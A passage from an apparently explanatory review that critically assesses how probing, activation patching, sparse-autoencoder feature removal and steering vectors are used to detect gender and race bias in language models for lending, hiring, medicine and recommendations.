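where a is the activation, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. The training doesn't involve the language model's decisions at all, so the probe's accuracy can't show what those decisions depend on.

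Suppose an activation has two entries. The first represents a loan applicant's income, and the second is +1 for women and −1 for men. Later layers use only the first entry for the loan decision, and only the second to choose between "Mr" and "Ms" in the letter to the applicant. A probe that reads the second entry will always be right about gender, but reversing that entry's sign will change only the title in the letter, not the loan decision.

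High probe accuracy can also be misleading. If the same names appear in the training and test prompts, the probe can learn each name separately instead of anything general about gender. If two sets of prompts use visibly different words, a classifier that only counts words might distinguish them just as well. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form or at another position, so low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent.

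### Gender-associated wording

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied gendered writing style, a signal that users rarely choose deliberately. Linguists have found that women, on average, use more hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and expressive adjectives than men, and more often write "we" instead of "I". Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, each in a women-associated and a men-associated style. Four models then responded to both versions.

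The women-associated requests generally led to less formal and more readable text. The differences were modest. In one experiment, job applications written for the two styles had average US school grade levels of about 13.3 and 13.7.

That experiment also added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name, but the name's gender had no significant effect on the complexity of the text. Van Koevering and Field then trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B, which identified the name's gender with 71.7% accuracy, where chance is 50%. They conclude that the network encodes the gender but does not use it when generating text.

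This would be a good example of encoding without use, but the two results apparently come from different models. A footnote attributes the behavioural results to GPT-4 unless otherwise stated. The argument would also need evidence that the name has no effect in Llama.

The probe for writing style reached 98.8% accuracy, which isn't surprising, since the women-associated email requests contained 9.0 hedges on average and the men-associated ones 3.3. Van Koevering and Field take the lower accuracy for names as a sign that names take up less room in the model's activations. But they averaged the activations over all the tokens in each prompt. A name is only a few tokens long, while hedges and pronouns occur throughout, so averaging would dilute the name even if the model represented it clearly.

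#### A shift in the output has no direction

Van Koevering and Field then turned to activation patching, using 1,034 pairs of prompts and all 28 layers of the Llama model. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations from the women-associated prompt with those from the men-associated one. They measured the effect on the next token with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × ln(P(token) ÷ Q(token)),

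where P contains the probabilities after the patch and Q those before it. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive if they differ in any way.

The average divergence was 6.57 at the first layer and still 5.44 at layer 22. If the patched model is almost certain of its next word, a divergence of 6.57 means the unpatched model gave that word a probability of about 0.14%. The wording of a request therefore strongly influences how the model begins its reply, which supports the second claim.

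The divergence can't support the third claim, because it doesn't show whether a reply became better or worse. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Subject" 80% of the time, and with "Dear" and "Sure" 10% of the time each. One patch swaps the probabilities of "Subject" and "Dear", both of which could open a formal email. Another swaps those of "Subject" and "Sure", so most replies open with a chatty remark. The divergence is 1.46 in both cases.

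It also covers only the next token, whereas the differences in formality and readability appeared in whole documents. A more relevant experiment would be to let the patched model write the complete email and check whether its formality moved towards that of the men-associated version. Van Koevering and Field also report no placebo pairs, such as two paraphrases in the same style. Such pairs might also lead to different first words.

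The values may be similar across layers because of the method. If a patch replaces everything that one layer passes to the next, the later layers continue the other prompt's run and produce its output, whichever layer the researcher chose. The similar values would then be little evidence of where the model processes gendered wording.

The two versions of a request also differ in more than style. Human raters gave the women-associated rewrites 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the men-associated ones and 4.37 for real prompts. In one pair, about a cover letter for a sailing instructor, only the women-associated version states a gender, by mentioning "her passion" for sailing. In another pair, one version asks for guidance on writing an email, while the other describes the email the user needs to send. A model that gives advice for the first and a draft for the second is answering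 two different requests.

Plainer text might weaken a user's job application but improve their email to colleagues. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of documents, which it had also written, for how competent the writer seemed. It judged the writer of the men-associated version more competent in 25 cases and the writer of the women-associated version in 11, with 67 ties. This suggests a disadvantage for women, but evidence from human recruiters would be much stronger.

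The thesis *Inferred Author Gender as a Variable Affecting LLM Behaviour* presents evidence that GPT-2 estimates whether a text's author is a man or a woman, and that interventions based on a probe for this estimate change what the model writes. Some of the changes reflect stereotypes. The thesis describes how GPT-2 uses gender but deliberately does not classify the model's behaviour as "biased" or "unbiased".

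### Gender and race in clinical text

In medicine, a patient's group is often relevant. About 76% of people with multiple sclerosis in the United States are women, so a model that writes realistic case descriptions should make about that share of the patients women. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, found that OLMo 7B exaggerated the share, making the patient a woman in 94% of cases. It also exaggerated the share for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, with women making up 98% of the patients in its descriptions and 64% in reality.

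To find where the model represents gender, Ahsan and colleagues ran the prompt "The patient is Male" and stored the MLP output at the word "Male". They inserted it at the name of the disease while the model processed a request for a case description, and calculated a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p* − p) ÷ (1 − p),

where p is the original probability of "Male" and p* the probability after the patch. If the patch raises the probability from 6% to 53%, for example, it has covered half of the distance to certainty, so the score is 0.5.

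The strongest effect came from layer 18, near the middle of the model. When the researchers doubled the inserted activation, the model described every patient as a man, and the rest of each description changed little. An activation taken from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer had the same effect, so the method doesn't depend on an explicit gender word.

The model's representation of race was more spread out than that of gender. Patching had some effect at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, across several tokens, but no single layer controlled the patient's race as reliably as layer 18 controlled gender. Patching up to 11 neighbouring layers together worked best.

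The published version of the study adds three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 32B. In OLMo 2 32B, an unscaled patch at one layer made 96% of the multiple sclerosis patients men. In sarcoidosis cases, a scaled patch at one layer produced the intended race only 8% of the time, compared with 76% for a patch across neighbouring layers. Gemma showed a similar contrast. In Llama, a scaled patch at one layer produced the intended race in 66% of hepatitis B cases, so the difference between gender and race was less clear.

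These patches show where inserted information about gender can control the output, but they do not show that the model's exaggerated association between women and multiple sclerosis originates there. Being able to change the patient's gender is also not the same as correcting the bias, because a model that describes only men with multiple sclerosis is much further from the real rate than one that describes 94% women.

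#### Did patching reveal a new gap in depression risk?

Ahsan and colleagues also asked OLMo 7B whether patients with anxiety were at risk of depression. They used 1,000 hospital summaries, all originally about women. For the gender test, they replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient", then patched in the activation for "Male" or "Female". For the race test, they patched in the activation for "White" or "Black". The gap is the difference between the shares of patients the model considered at risk under the two patches, averaged over four wordings of the question.

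An earlier version of the paper by Ahsan and colleagues includes a simpler comparison, in which the prompt states the patient's group.

| Comparison | Gap under patching | Gap with an explicit label |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 3.50 ± 2.2 percentage points | 3.6 percentage points |
| Black patients minus white patients | 8.25 ± 5.8 percentage points | 4.3 percentage points |

For gender, patching gave almost exactly the same result as adding an explicit label to the prompt. For race, the gap was nearly twice as large with patching as with the label, but the uncertainty is too great to conclude that patching detects bias that the label doesn't. If the ± values are standard deviations over the four wordings, the 95% confidence intervals for patching run from 0.0 to 7.0 points for gender and from −1.0 to 17.5 for race. Both intervals include the corresponding result for explicit labels,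 which has no error range.

The size of the gap under patching also depends on how much the researchers scaled the inserted activation. They doubled it, a value they chose by trying the method on 100 summaries, but no multiplier corresponds naturally to "a Black patient". The patch also did not always work as intended. When the question asked for the patient's group as well, the patched model named the intended gender about 95% of the time and the intended race about 78%.

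The depression test also made little use of the earlier localisation. Ahsan and colleagues patched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, rather than the MLP output at the name of a disease, so the result doesn't depend on whether a particular MLP layer encodes gender.

A second test led to a similar conclusion. The researchers asked the model to list possible diagnoses for a teaching case and recorded how high it ranked the correct one. The average rank differed by 0.24 between male and female patients and by 0.08 between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but they may not hold for other cases. The test used only one case for gender and one for race, each sampled 500 times. Explicit labels and patching again showed a similar trend.

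Patching was used because models may suppress a bias when a prompt names the patient's group. To show this, a study would need a case where patching reveals a gap that explicit labels, names and other ordinary signals do not, and neither test provides one. Patching can still assign a group without adding words to the file, which could be useful when a model recognises explicit labels as a fairness test.

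It is also unclear whether the gaps are unfair. Ahsan and colleagues cite evidence that doctors diagnose depression more often in women and in Black adults. A model that predicts a higher risk for these patients might be accurate, or it might be repeating doctors' biases. Comparing its predictions with past diagnoses couldn't settle this, because those diagnoses could contain the same biases. A better test would follow the patients and assess all of them for depression in the same way. The consequences also matter, because a positive answer might lead to helpful screening for one patient but cause a doctor to dismiss another's physical symptoms.

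### Removing a stereotype without removing recognition

If knowing a group and acting on it are separate, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. Shan and Mueller tested this in Gemma 2 9B. They asked it to label names by race or gender, where a group is the correct answer, and to label 41 occupations in the same way, where a group is not the correct answer. They also asked it which level of education each occupation requires.

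They selected SAE features mainly by correlation and by attribution. Correlation picks features that tend to be active when a particular group label is present. Like a probe, it provides evidence that the model encodes the group. Attribution uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the model's answer, so it provides evidence that the model uses the feature. In each experiment, they zeroed up to 100 features per layer.

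The table shows how removing features selected on the task with names affected the results for race. The stereotype score is the KL divergence between the distribution of races the model assigned to an occupation and an equal split among all four races, averaged over occupations.

| Features removed | Names with correct race | Stereotype score for occupations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
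| Selected by attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Selected by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Selected by both | 95.1% | 1.784 |

Removing the attribution features lowered the stereotype score by 34.2%, while accuracy on names fell by only 2.1%. Removing the features that only tracked race raised the stereotype score by 23.6%. Looking for features that encode a group is therefore a poor way to choose which ones to remove.

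Attribution did much worse for education. Removing the features with the greatest estimated effect on the education answers raised the education score by 75.5%. This experiment was separate from the one that reduced the race score by 34.2%. Removing features that attribution selected on the task of assigning races to occupations had the side effect of raising the education score by 19%.

Shan and Mueller call the failure "prior collapse" because the model defaulted to the most common answer. Before the removal, it assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's degree 25% of the time. Afterwards, it always chose a bachelor's degree.

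Removing correlation features instead lowered the education score by 30.7%. But the share of answers that gave lawyers a doctorate fell from 100% to 43%, and 29% gave them only a bachelor's degree. American lawyers normally need a professional doctorate, so the average score can improve while answers about particular occupations get worse.

#### What counts as an unbiased answer

Shan and Mueller compare the model's answers on education with US labour statistics, but they compare its answers on race and gender with equal shares. By that standard, an unbiased model would call a quarter of engineers Black, a quarter white, a quarter Asian and a quarter Hispanic. This standard is questionable because a model that associates no race with any particular occupation can still score as biased. If its answers for every occupation were 60% white, 19% Hispanic, 13% Black and 8% Asian, roughly like the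 US population, it would score about 0.43, nearly half of Gemma's original score.

The problem is that the score combines two things:

average divergence from equal shares = average divergence from the model's own overall shares + divergence of those overall shares from equal shares.

The first term on the right measures how much the model's answers differ between occupations, which is what most people would call an occupational stereotype. The second measures whether the model favours some races overall. With logarithms to base 2, a model that answers "White" for both CEOs and janitors gets a score of 2, and so does a model that answers "White" for CEOs and "Hispanic" for janitors. The first term is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, so reporting the terms separately would distinguish them. Without that breakdown, it isn't clear how much of the 34.2% reduction came from weaker stereotypes.

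Removing features may also move a model's answers closer to equal shares just by making them more erratic, without making the model fairer in any useful sense. The high accuracy on names is evidence against general damage. Removing the features selected by both methods nearly doubled the stereotype score, which is also evidence against it. However, the features with the highest attribution respond to things like dates, numbers and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller interpret them as signs of formal or technical language that the model associates with certain groups. They might also be features that help the model write an orderly list.

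The results also depend on the format. When the model had to write the race before the occupation instead of after it, removing race features lowered its accuracy on names and increased the stereotype score.

For gender, removing attribution features improved the occupation score only slightly, lowering it by 6.1%, from 0.686 to 0.644. The researchers asked about each occupation only eight times. The reported drops of 0.54 for CEO and supervisor are exactly what results if one of eight identical answers changes, and the drop of 0.59 for cook fits one change among seven valid answers. Averaged over 41 occupations, these three drops account for 0.041 of the 0.042 improvement.

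A test on Winogender, a benchmark of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, provides better evidence. In 240 of its sentences, the correct interpretation conflicts with the stereotype for the occupation. Removing attribution features raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%, and accuracy on the whole benchmark also improved. But removing the other selections of features worked almost as well, raising accuracy to between 78.3% and 78.9%. None of the selections was random, so it's hard to tell how much the choice of features mattered.

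### Finding reliance on gender when the labels can't reveal it

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, included random features as a control in an experiment on a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses. The classifier could get every training example right by relying on gender, profession or any mixture of the two, so testing it on more biographies of the same kind could not reveal which information it used.

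Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Estimate which SAE features contribute most to the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person examine each feature, using the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the final layer of the classifier on the original data.

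For a classifier based on Gemma 2 2B, the first step found 46 features, and the researchers judged 43 of them irrelevant. Some of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, a classifier that ignores gender should match it 50% of the time.

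| Classifier | Output matches profession | Output matches gender | Accuracy for the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| 43 random features removed | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| 43 irrelevant features removed | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

This experiment supports all three claims. The features contained information about gender, removing them changed the classifier's answers in the expected way, and removing random features had no such effect. Using gender was also clearly wrong, because the task was to identify a person's profession, which gender does not determine.

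The retrained classifier hardly relied on gender, even though gender still predicted every label in the training data. This suggests that gender was no longer easy to read from the remaining activations. In Pythia 70M, a much smaller model, removing 55 of 67 features and retraining raised accuracy for the worst group from 24.4% to 89.0%.

SHIFT did not always beat simpler methods. Marks and colleagues compared it with concept bottleneck probing, which trains a classifier only on how closely each biography matches a list of chosen concepts. In Gemma, concept bottleneck probing reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, well above SHIFT without retraining but below SHIFT with retraining.

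A behavioural test could also have found the problem. An auditor could make prompt pairs by swapping the pronouns and names in each biography, which requires no new labels because the profession stays the same. But the auditor would have to suspect gender first, whereas someone examining features might notice a signal nobody had thought to test. The experiment is only weak evidence of that advantage, because the researchers created the overlap between gender and profession themselves and knew what to look for.

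The human judgement that SHIFT requires would be harder in lending than in the biographies, where a feature for women is fairly easy to tell from a feature for nursing. In a mortgage file, a feature for a particular neighbourhood might carry information about both property values and the race of the residents. Removing it could reduce racial bias but also discard information that a lender may legitimately use.

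## Equal outputs with group information inside

The classifier that confused nurses with women gave visibly different answers for men and women once Marks and colleagues tested it on balanced biographies. Some researchers make a bolder claim, that a model can be biased even when its outputs treat the groups alike. Tripathy and Buckmann argue this for mortgage decisions, and their case comes down to four premises:

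1. The model passes a behavioural test, for example by approving Black-associated and white-associated names at the same rate.
2. The model's activations differ between the two groups of names.
3. This difference can change the model's decisions.
4. It could do so in real use.

If all four are true, the test missed a bias. But a model can encode a person's group without using it, so different activations alone are weak evidence of bias. If the difference changes decisions only when a researcher alters the activations, the researcher has found a way to make the model discriminate but hasn't shown that it would do so without the intervention.

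Even passing a test may be weak evidence that a model is fair. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silenced Biases* that many benchmarks count a model's refusal to answer as fairness.

### Why circuit searches struggle with a zero gap

If the average output gap is zero, a circuit search has no effect to attribute to the model's parts, and the usual faithfulness score would require dividing by zero. The names may still affect the model, because the effects of two pathways can cancel out.

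In an invented example, a lending model's preference for approval, the logit of "approve" minus the logit of "deny", is 1.0 for an application with a white-associated name. When the name is Black-associated, an early layer encodes this and passes it to two attention heads. Head A lowers the preference by 0.8 and head B raises it by 0.8, so the preference is still 1.0. A researcher then runs the model on the application with the white-associated name and copies in activations from the run with the Black-associated name.

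| Activation copied | Preference for approval | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 |
| Head A | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Head B | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| Both heads | 1.0 | 0 |
| Early layer | 1.0 | 0 |

Patching one head at a time reveals both pathways, but patching the early layer where they begin reveals neither, because their effects cancel. EAP would score the connection from the early layer to head A at −0.8 and the connection to head B at +0.8, while a method that scores whole components would give the early layer zero.

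Gradient-based scores can also miss components whose effects cancel only partly. *AtP* describes components whose direct effect on the output opposes their effect through later layers. The gradient adds the two effects, so a modest error in either can bring the estimate close to zero even if the real total effect isn't. Setting the gradient to zero at a later layer disrupts the cancellation. In two of the worst misses that this corrected, the components' direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects.

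A researcher who finds heads A and B still has no output gap to check them against. In a model with hundreds of heads, many will respond slightly to any change of name, and their effects may roughly cancel even if no mechanism is hiding a bias. Placebo pairs would show whether opposing effects of 0.8 are unusual.

Cancellation also harms nobody as long as it holds for every applicant. Suppose head B responds only when the credit score is high. Applicants with low scores and Black-associated names would lose the full 0.8. The average over all applicants would understate their loss, but an auditor could find it without patching by reporting results separately for each range of credit scores.

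### Equal approvals in the mortgage experiment

Tripathy and Buckmann ran their 1,500 pairs through the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. It approved only the applicant with the white-associated name in 12 of these, and only the one with the Black-associated name in the other 10. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the same names recur.

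They also compared the groups within each range of credit scores and found no significant difference in either the decisions or the model's preference for approval. This makes it unlikely that a large penalty at some credit scores was cancelling out a bonus at others.

The researchers subtracted the model's activation for the white-associated name from its activation for the Black-associated name at the last token, then averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret the growth as amplification of a racial signal and the fall as a final safeguard.

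The racial difference did not grow much relative to the activations as a whole. It was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where its absolute growth began, and at layer 46, where it peaked, so the activations must have grown by a similar factor.

The fall in the last layer may have a technical explanation. The study's software library normally rescales the last state before returning it, which would shrink the difference along with everything else. The activations within each pair also pointed in slightly less similar directions in the last layer than before, whereas a safeguard that removed the racial difference should have made them more similar.

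To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they took 100 new pairs and selected the 32 applications with white-associated names that the model approved. They multiplied the average difference by up to 40 and added it to the activations for these applications. At the highest strength, adding it at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Adding it at early or late layers had little effect.

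Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B also had nearly equal approval rates and differences that grew across the layers, but they responded differently to steering. In Qwen, steering worked best in later layers, and it worked best on applications with Black-associated names, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama, steering produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where it had an effect, the two permitted answers had a combined probability below 50%, so the model was no longer following the instruction to answer "A" or "B".

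The researchers blocked every token except the two answers, so even a badly disrupted model had to approve or deny. The same failure could occur in any study that restricts answers this way, so such studies should report how likely the permitted answers were before the restriction.

Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for SAE features that differed between the groups at four layers of Gemma, after controlling for the financial details. The features that differed most had no apparent connection to race. They suggest that the model spreads racial information over many features, or that their SAEs, with about 16,000 features each, were too small to isolate it. The average difference may also partly reflect other properties of the 30 names, such as their age or rarity.

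### A push forty times the normal size

Swapping the names moves the average activation by about 1% of its size, so multiplying that difference by 40 moves it by about 40%. If the change is perpendicular to the original activation, the multiplied difference turns the activation by about 22 degrees, whereas the original difference would turn it by about half a degree. The model may never reach the state produced by the multiplied difference on a real application.

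The lowest nonzero strength they tested was 5. The behavioural test comes closest to an experiment at strength 1, because it changes the name and lets the activations change naturally. It showed no effect.

Suppose steering at strength 40 lowers the preference for approval by 4. If the response were proportional, the ordinary difference between the names would lower it by 0.1, and a test with 1,500 pairs might well detect that. There may be no gap because the model responds to steering only far outside its normal range, or because something else that changes with the name offsets the effect, like head B in the invented example. Only the second would be a bias concealed by cancellation, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

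#### Placebo and cross-layer vectors of different lengths

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the steering with vectors from their placebo pairs. These reversed far fewer decisions, which the researchers take as evidence that the effect depends on race. But the placebo vectors were also much shorter, and the researchers do not report rescaling them. If a placebo vector is a fifth as long as the racial one, steering with it at strength 40 is equal in size to steering with the racial vector at strength 8. A fair comparison would give both vectors the same length before adding them. It should also include random vectors of that length, to show how many approvals remain after steering of this size in any direction.

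Vector length is a problem for their cross-layer experiment too. Steering at late layers had little effect, so they tested whether the large differences there were just noise by adding the vectors from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at a strength of only 10, and they concluded that the late difference is an amplified signal relevant to the decision.

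But the late vector was longer. If each vector is 1% of the size of its own layer's activations, and activations grew fourfold between layers 24 and 46, then the late vector is 4% of the size of the activations at layer 24. Multiplying it by 10 there gives a push of 40%, the same as multiplying layer 24's own vector by 40. The factor of four is invented, but the researchers don't report matching the vectors' lengths here either, so the late vector's apparent strength may be partly or entirely due to its size.

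#### What the asymmetry can show

Steering was much better at turning approvals of white-associated names into denials than at turning denials of Black-associated names into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann regard this asymmetry as a directional bias that no behavioural test could reveal. But the two cases also differ in how close the original decision may have been. Suppose the model's preference for approval is +1 for an approved application and −4 for a denied one. Shifting each by 2 towards the opposite decision reverses only the approval. The researchers drew incomes and loan amounts at random, so many of the denied applications may have been far from approval.

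A better comparison is between approved applications from both groups, pushed in opposite directions. The study included this comparison and reported that the reverse push was markedly less effective. The change in the preference for approval would be more informative than the number of reversals, because it doesn't depend on how close each application was to the threshold. The opposite pattern in Qwen could mean that training left different biases in the two models, or that the average difference between the two sets of 15 names represents something different in each model.

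### Could the difference matter in real use?

To show that the internal difference matters in practice, researchers must test changes that could happen to a deployed model, such as new instructions or further training. Tripathy and Buckmann tested both. They searched for instructions that would bias the underwriter without mentioning race, and they trained a very small part of it to discriminate. Both methods produced racial gaps on held-back names, although the gap from the instructions varied widely and nearly disappeared in one of four runs.

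The search for instructions is itself a behavioural test, because it scored each candidate instruction by the underwriter's probability of approval and didn't use the activations. An auditor could have run the same search and found the same weakness without looking inside the model. Some of the successful instructions also invited the underwriter to consider the applicant's name, which no careful lender would do. A more relevant search would be limited to instructions that a lender might write, such as a request to be cautious with unusual applications.

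The further training is weaker evidence about the original model, because the researchers rewarded it for denying applicants with Black-associated names, and a model can learn many arbitrary rules this way. The rule carried over to new names, which does show that the model could recognise something common to the names in each group. To show that it was especially prone to discriminate by race, the researchers would have to train the original model in the same way to deny people with, say, longer surnames, and find that this took more training.

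Behavioural tests can also record more than approvals and denials. An audit summarised in *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* used real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. Models from three leading firms recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and the disparities were largest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals but only reduced the gap in interest rates. An audit of approvals alone would have missed the remaining bias, but asking for an interest rate was enough to reveal it.

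### Different scores for competence, similar hiring rates

A difference between groups is more worrying if it concerns something the decision should depend on. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents a person's expertise. To find it, they averaged the activations over statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average over statements by novices. The expertise score is how far an activation lies along this direction.

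In one paper, researchers added descriptions such as "I'm a woman" to questions about 20 occupations. They found that the scores varied with the user's gender, race and income, while the reading level of the answers varied mainly with income. However, they write in a caption that they observed no significant differences by gender or race. The pattern did not follow a simple stereotype, since Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

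In a hiring task with 111 résumés, scores again differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. Steering against the expertise direction lowered the hiring rate from 78.4% to 52.7% in Gemma 2 9B and from 95.3% to 41.2% in Llama 3 8B. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the direction influences hiring and that behavioural tests underestimate bias.

If a person's group changes the expertise score, and the score changes the hiring decision, hiring rates should differ between groups too. If they don't, the effect may be too small for the test to detect. Suppose lowering the score by 10 units reduces hiring by 25 percentage points, and two groups differ by 0.1 units. The expected gap is then 0.25 points, but a single résumé out of 111 changes the rate by 0.9 points. Detecting the gap would require using more résumés or recording logits instead of decisions.

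It is also possible that the decision doesn't normally depend on this score. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. The direction therefore doesn't seem to explain how Llama chooses between candidates, even though steering along it greatly changed the hiring rate. Fuentes and Mueller say only that such latent biases could "in theory" affect a model's responses.

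### Steering as an audit, checked against names

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) avoid making unnaturally large changes to a model's activations. They derive a gender direction from sentences containing gendered language and measure how widely the activations normally vary along it. This range sets the scale, with −1 corresponding to strongly masculine text and +1 to strongly feminine text. For each loan application, with the applicant's gender removed, they delete the activations' component along this direction, then add the direction back at eleven strengths from −1 to +1. The bias score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the results.

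They compared these scores with two behavioural tests on 1,000 credit profiles. One test stated the applicant's gender, and the other used first names that are almost exclusively male or female. The table shows how many percentage points more likely the model was to predict bad credit for women than for men, so a negative number is in women's favour.

| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Strongly gendered names |
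|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B, adapted for finance | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

The steering figures are for one unit, and the full range from masculine to feminine is two units, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

For Llama, stating the gender revealed very little of the bias that steering suggested, but a second behavioural test, which used names, revealed most of it. For Ministral, the names test revealed more bias than steering did. The result for Fin-Llama3 is the most favourable to internal analysis. Stating the gender suggested a slight bias against women, while steering and the names test both suggested a bias in their favour, so an auditor who relied on the first test would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

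Cyberey and colleagues argue that input tests will always leave gaps because nobody can try every word that might imply a person's gender. That is true, but names are among the first things an auditor would try. The paper's results show that steering can point to a bias that one behavioural test misses, but not that it finds biases that a reasonable set of behavioural tests would miss.

The results for names also depend heavily on the choice of names. Including names with up to about 10% of bearers from the other gender shrank Llama's gap from 4.26 points to 1.26. Names that belong to only one gender may be rarer, or more typical of particular ethnic groups, so some of the larger gap may not be due to gender.

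#### When no behavioural test agrees

In another task, where the models judged defendants from a single utterance in either African American or mainstream English, the two kinds of audit gave conflicting results. Steering towards the Black end of a racial direction raised Llama's conviction rate by 3.21 points. Changing the dialect lowered it by 1.41 points, and stating that the speaker was Black lowered it by 14.44. Steering also raised the conviction rate in Ministral and Qwen 2.5 7B, while both behavioural tests lowered it.

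Cyberey and colleagues consider steering the more reliable method because directions derived from two datasets gave results with the same sign. But two directions built by the same method can share an error. For Saul 7B, a legal model, the two scores were also far apart, at 19.66 and 4.62 points, which the researchers attribute to the directions coming from different layers with different scales. Without a behavioural test that gives the same result, it isn't clear whether steering has revealed a hidden bias or created an effect that no real text would produce.

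They also checked whether steering disturbed the model's use of other information. For each item in a credit profile, they calculated the first-order Sobol index, the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the item explains by itself. Steering changed the indices of the most important items by no more than 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that steering doesn't disrupt the model's assessment of credit history or employment.

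The Sobol indices are weaker evidence that the direction contains only gender. If the direction also contained a little of the model's representation of good credit, steering would raise every applicant's rating by the same amount. This would leave the variation between applicants unchanged, so the Sobol indices would look perfect even though part of the measured "gender bias" came from something else.

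On college admissions and medical questions, both steering and the behavioural tests mostly showed differences of less than one percentage point. Because the method does not find bias in every task, the large scores in other tasks are worth following up with new prompts.

### Smaller internal gaps, larger output gaps

If group differences inside a model are a hidden form of bias, shrinking them should make its outputs fairer, or at least no less fair. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FairGap, a benchmark for models that recommend books, films and games. The two prompts in each pair describe a user with the same tastes and differ in one sentence, such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". FairGap measures how much the model's activations and its ten recommendations differ between the two prompts. The recommendation score runs from 0 for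 identical lists to 1 for completely different ones.

The researchers removed the average difference between the prompts for men and women from five layers. They measured the results for two models in three settings.

| Model and domain | Reduction in internal gap | Output gap before | Output gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, books | 1.7-fold | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, films | 7.4-fold | 0.400 | 0.499 |
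| Qwen3 32B, films | 7.9-fold | 0.359 | 0.764 |

Every time, the internal gap shrank but the lists for men and women became less alike. Lu and colleagues suggest that gender also affects the recommendations in ways the average difference doesn't capture, and that removing that difference destabilises the model. If steering just made the recommendations more erratic, any two prompts might produce less similar lists. Placebo pairs, such as two sentences about the user's handedness, would test this, but the researchers report none.

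In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, by contrast, neutralising race directions reduced bias. A list of ten titles may be easier to disrupt than a yes-or-no decision, because changing the first title changes the context in which the model chooses the next nine. An auditor can't treat the size of an internal gap as a measure of unfairness, because in FairGap the internal gap moved in the opposite direction from the output gap.

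#### How many users have a hidden gap?

Lu and colleagues also count the users for whom the activations changed a lot but the recommendations changed only a little. They call this "silent internal bias", and an audit of outputs could not detect it. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B showed this bias for 23.43% of users when changes above the median counted as large, and for 18.40% when only the top quarter of changes did.

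These shares are close to what two unrelated measures would produce. Half of all users are above the median for internal change, and by chance half of those would be below the median for output change, which makes 25%. With the stricter rule, the expected share is 0.25 × 0.75, or 18.75%. The internal and output measures were only weakly correlated, so a group of users with a supposedly hidden gap was bound to appear, and its existence doesn't show that the model is concealing anything.

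The internal measure also depends heavily on which tokens researchers use. For the same model and the same gender pairs, the average gap was 0.0398 at the words that state the gender, 0.0070 at the last token and 0.00005 when averaged over the whole prompt. The correlation between internal and output changes switched from negative to positive. In most FairGap settings, the output lists changed substantially rather than staying equal, so an ordinary behavioural test would already have given the auditor plenty to investigate.

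### The case that unused information is not discrimination

A critic can accept all these measurements and still deny that a model with equal outputs is biased, arguing that discrimination depends on how people are treated. If the model would give an applicant the same decision under either name, the applicant has lost nothing, whatever the model computed before answering. We judge loan officers in the same way. They usually learn an applicant's name and often infer their race, which the law allows as long as they disregard it. US mortgage lenders have to ask applicants about their race, partly so that regulators can check for discrimination.

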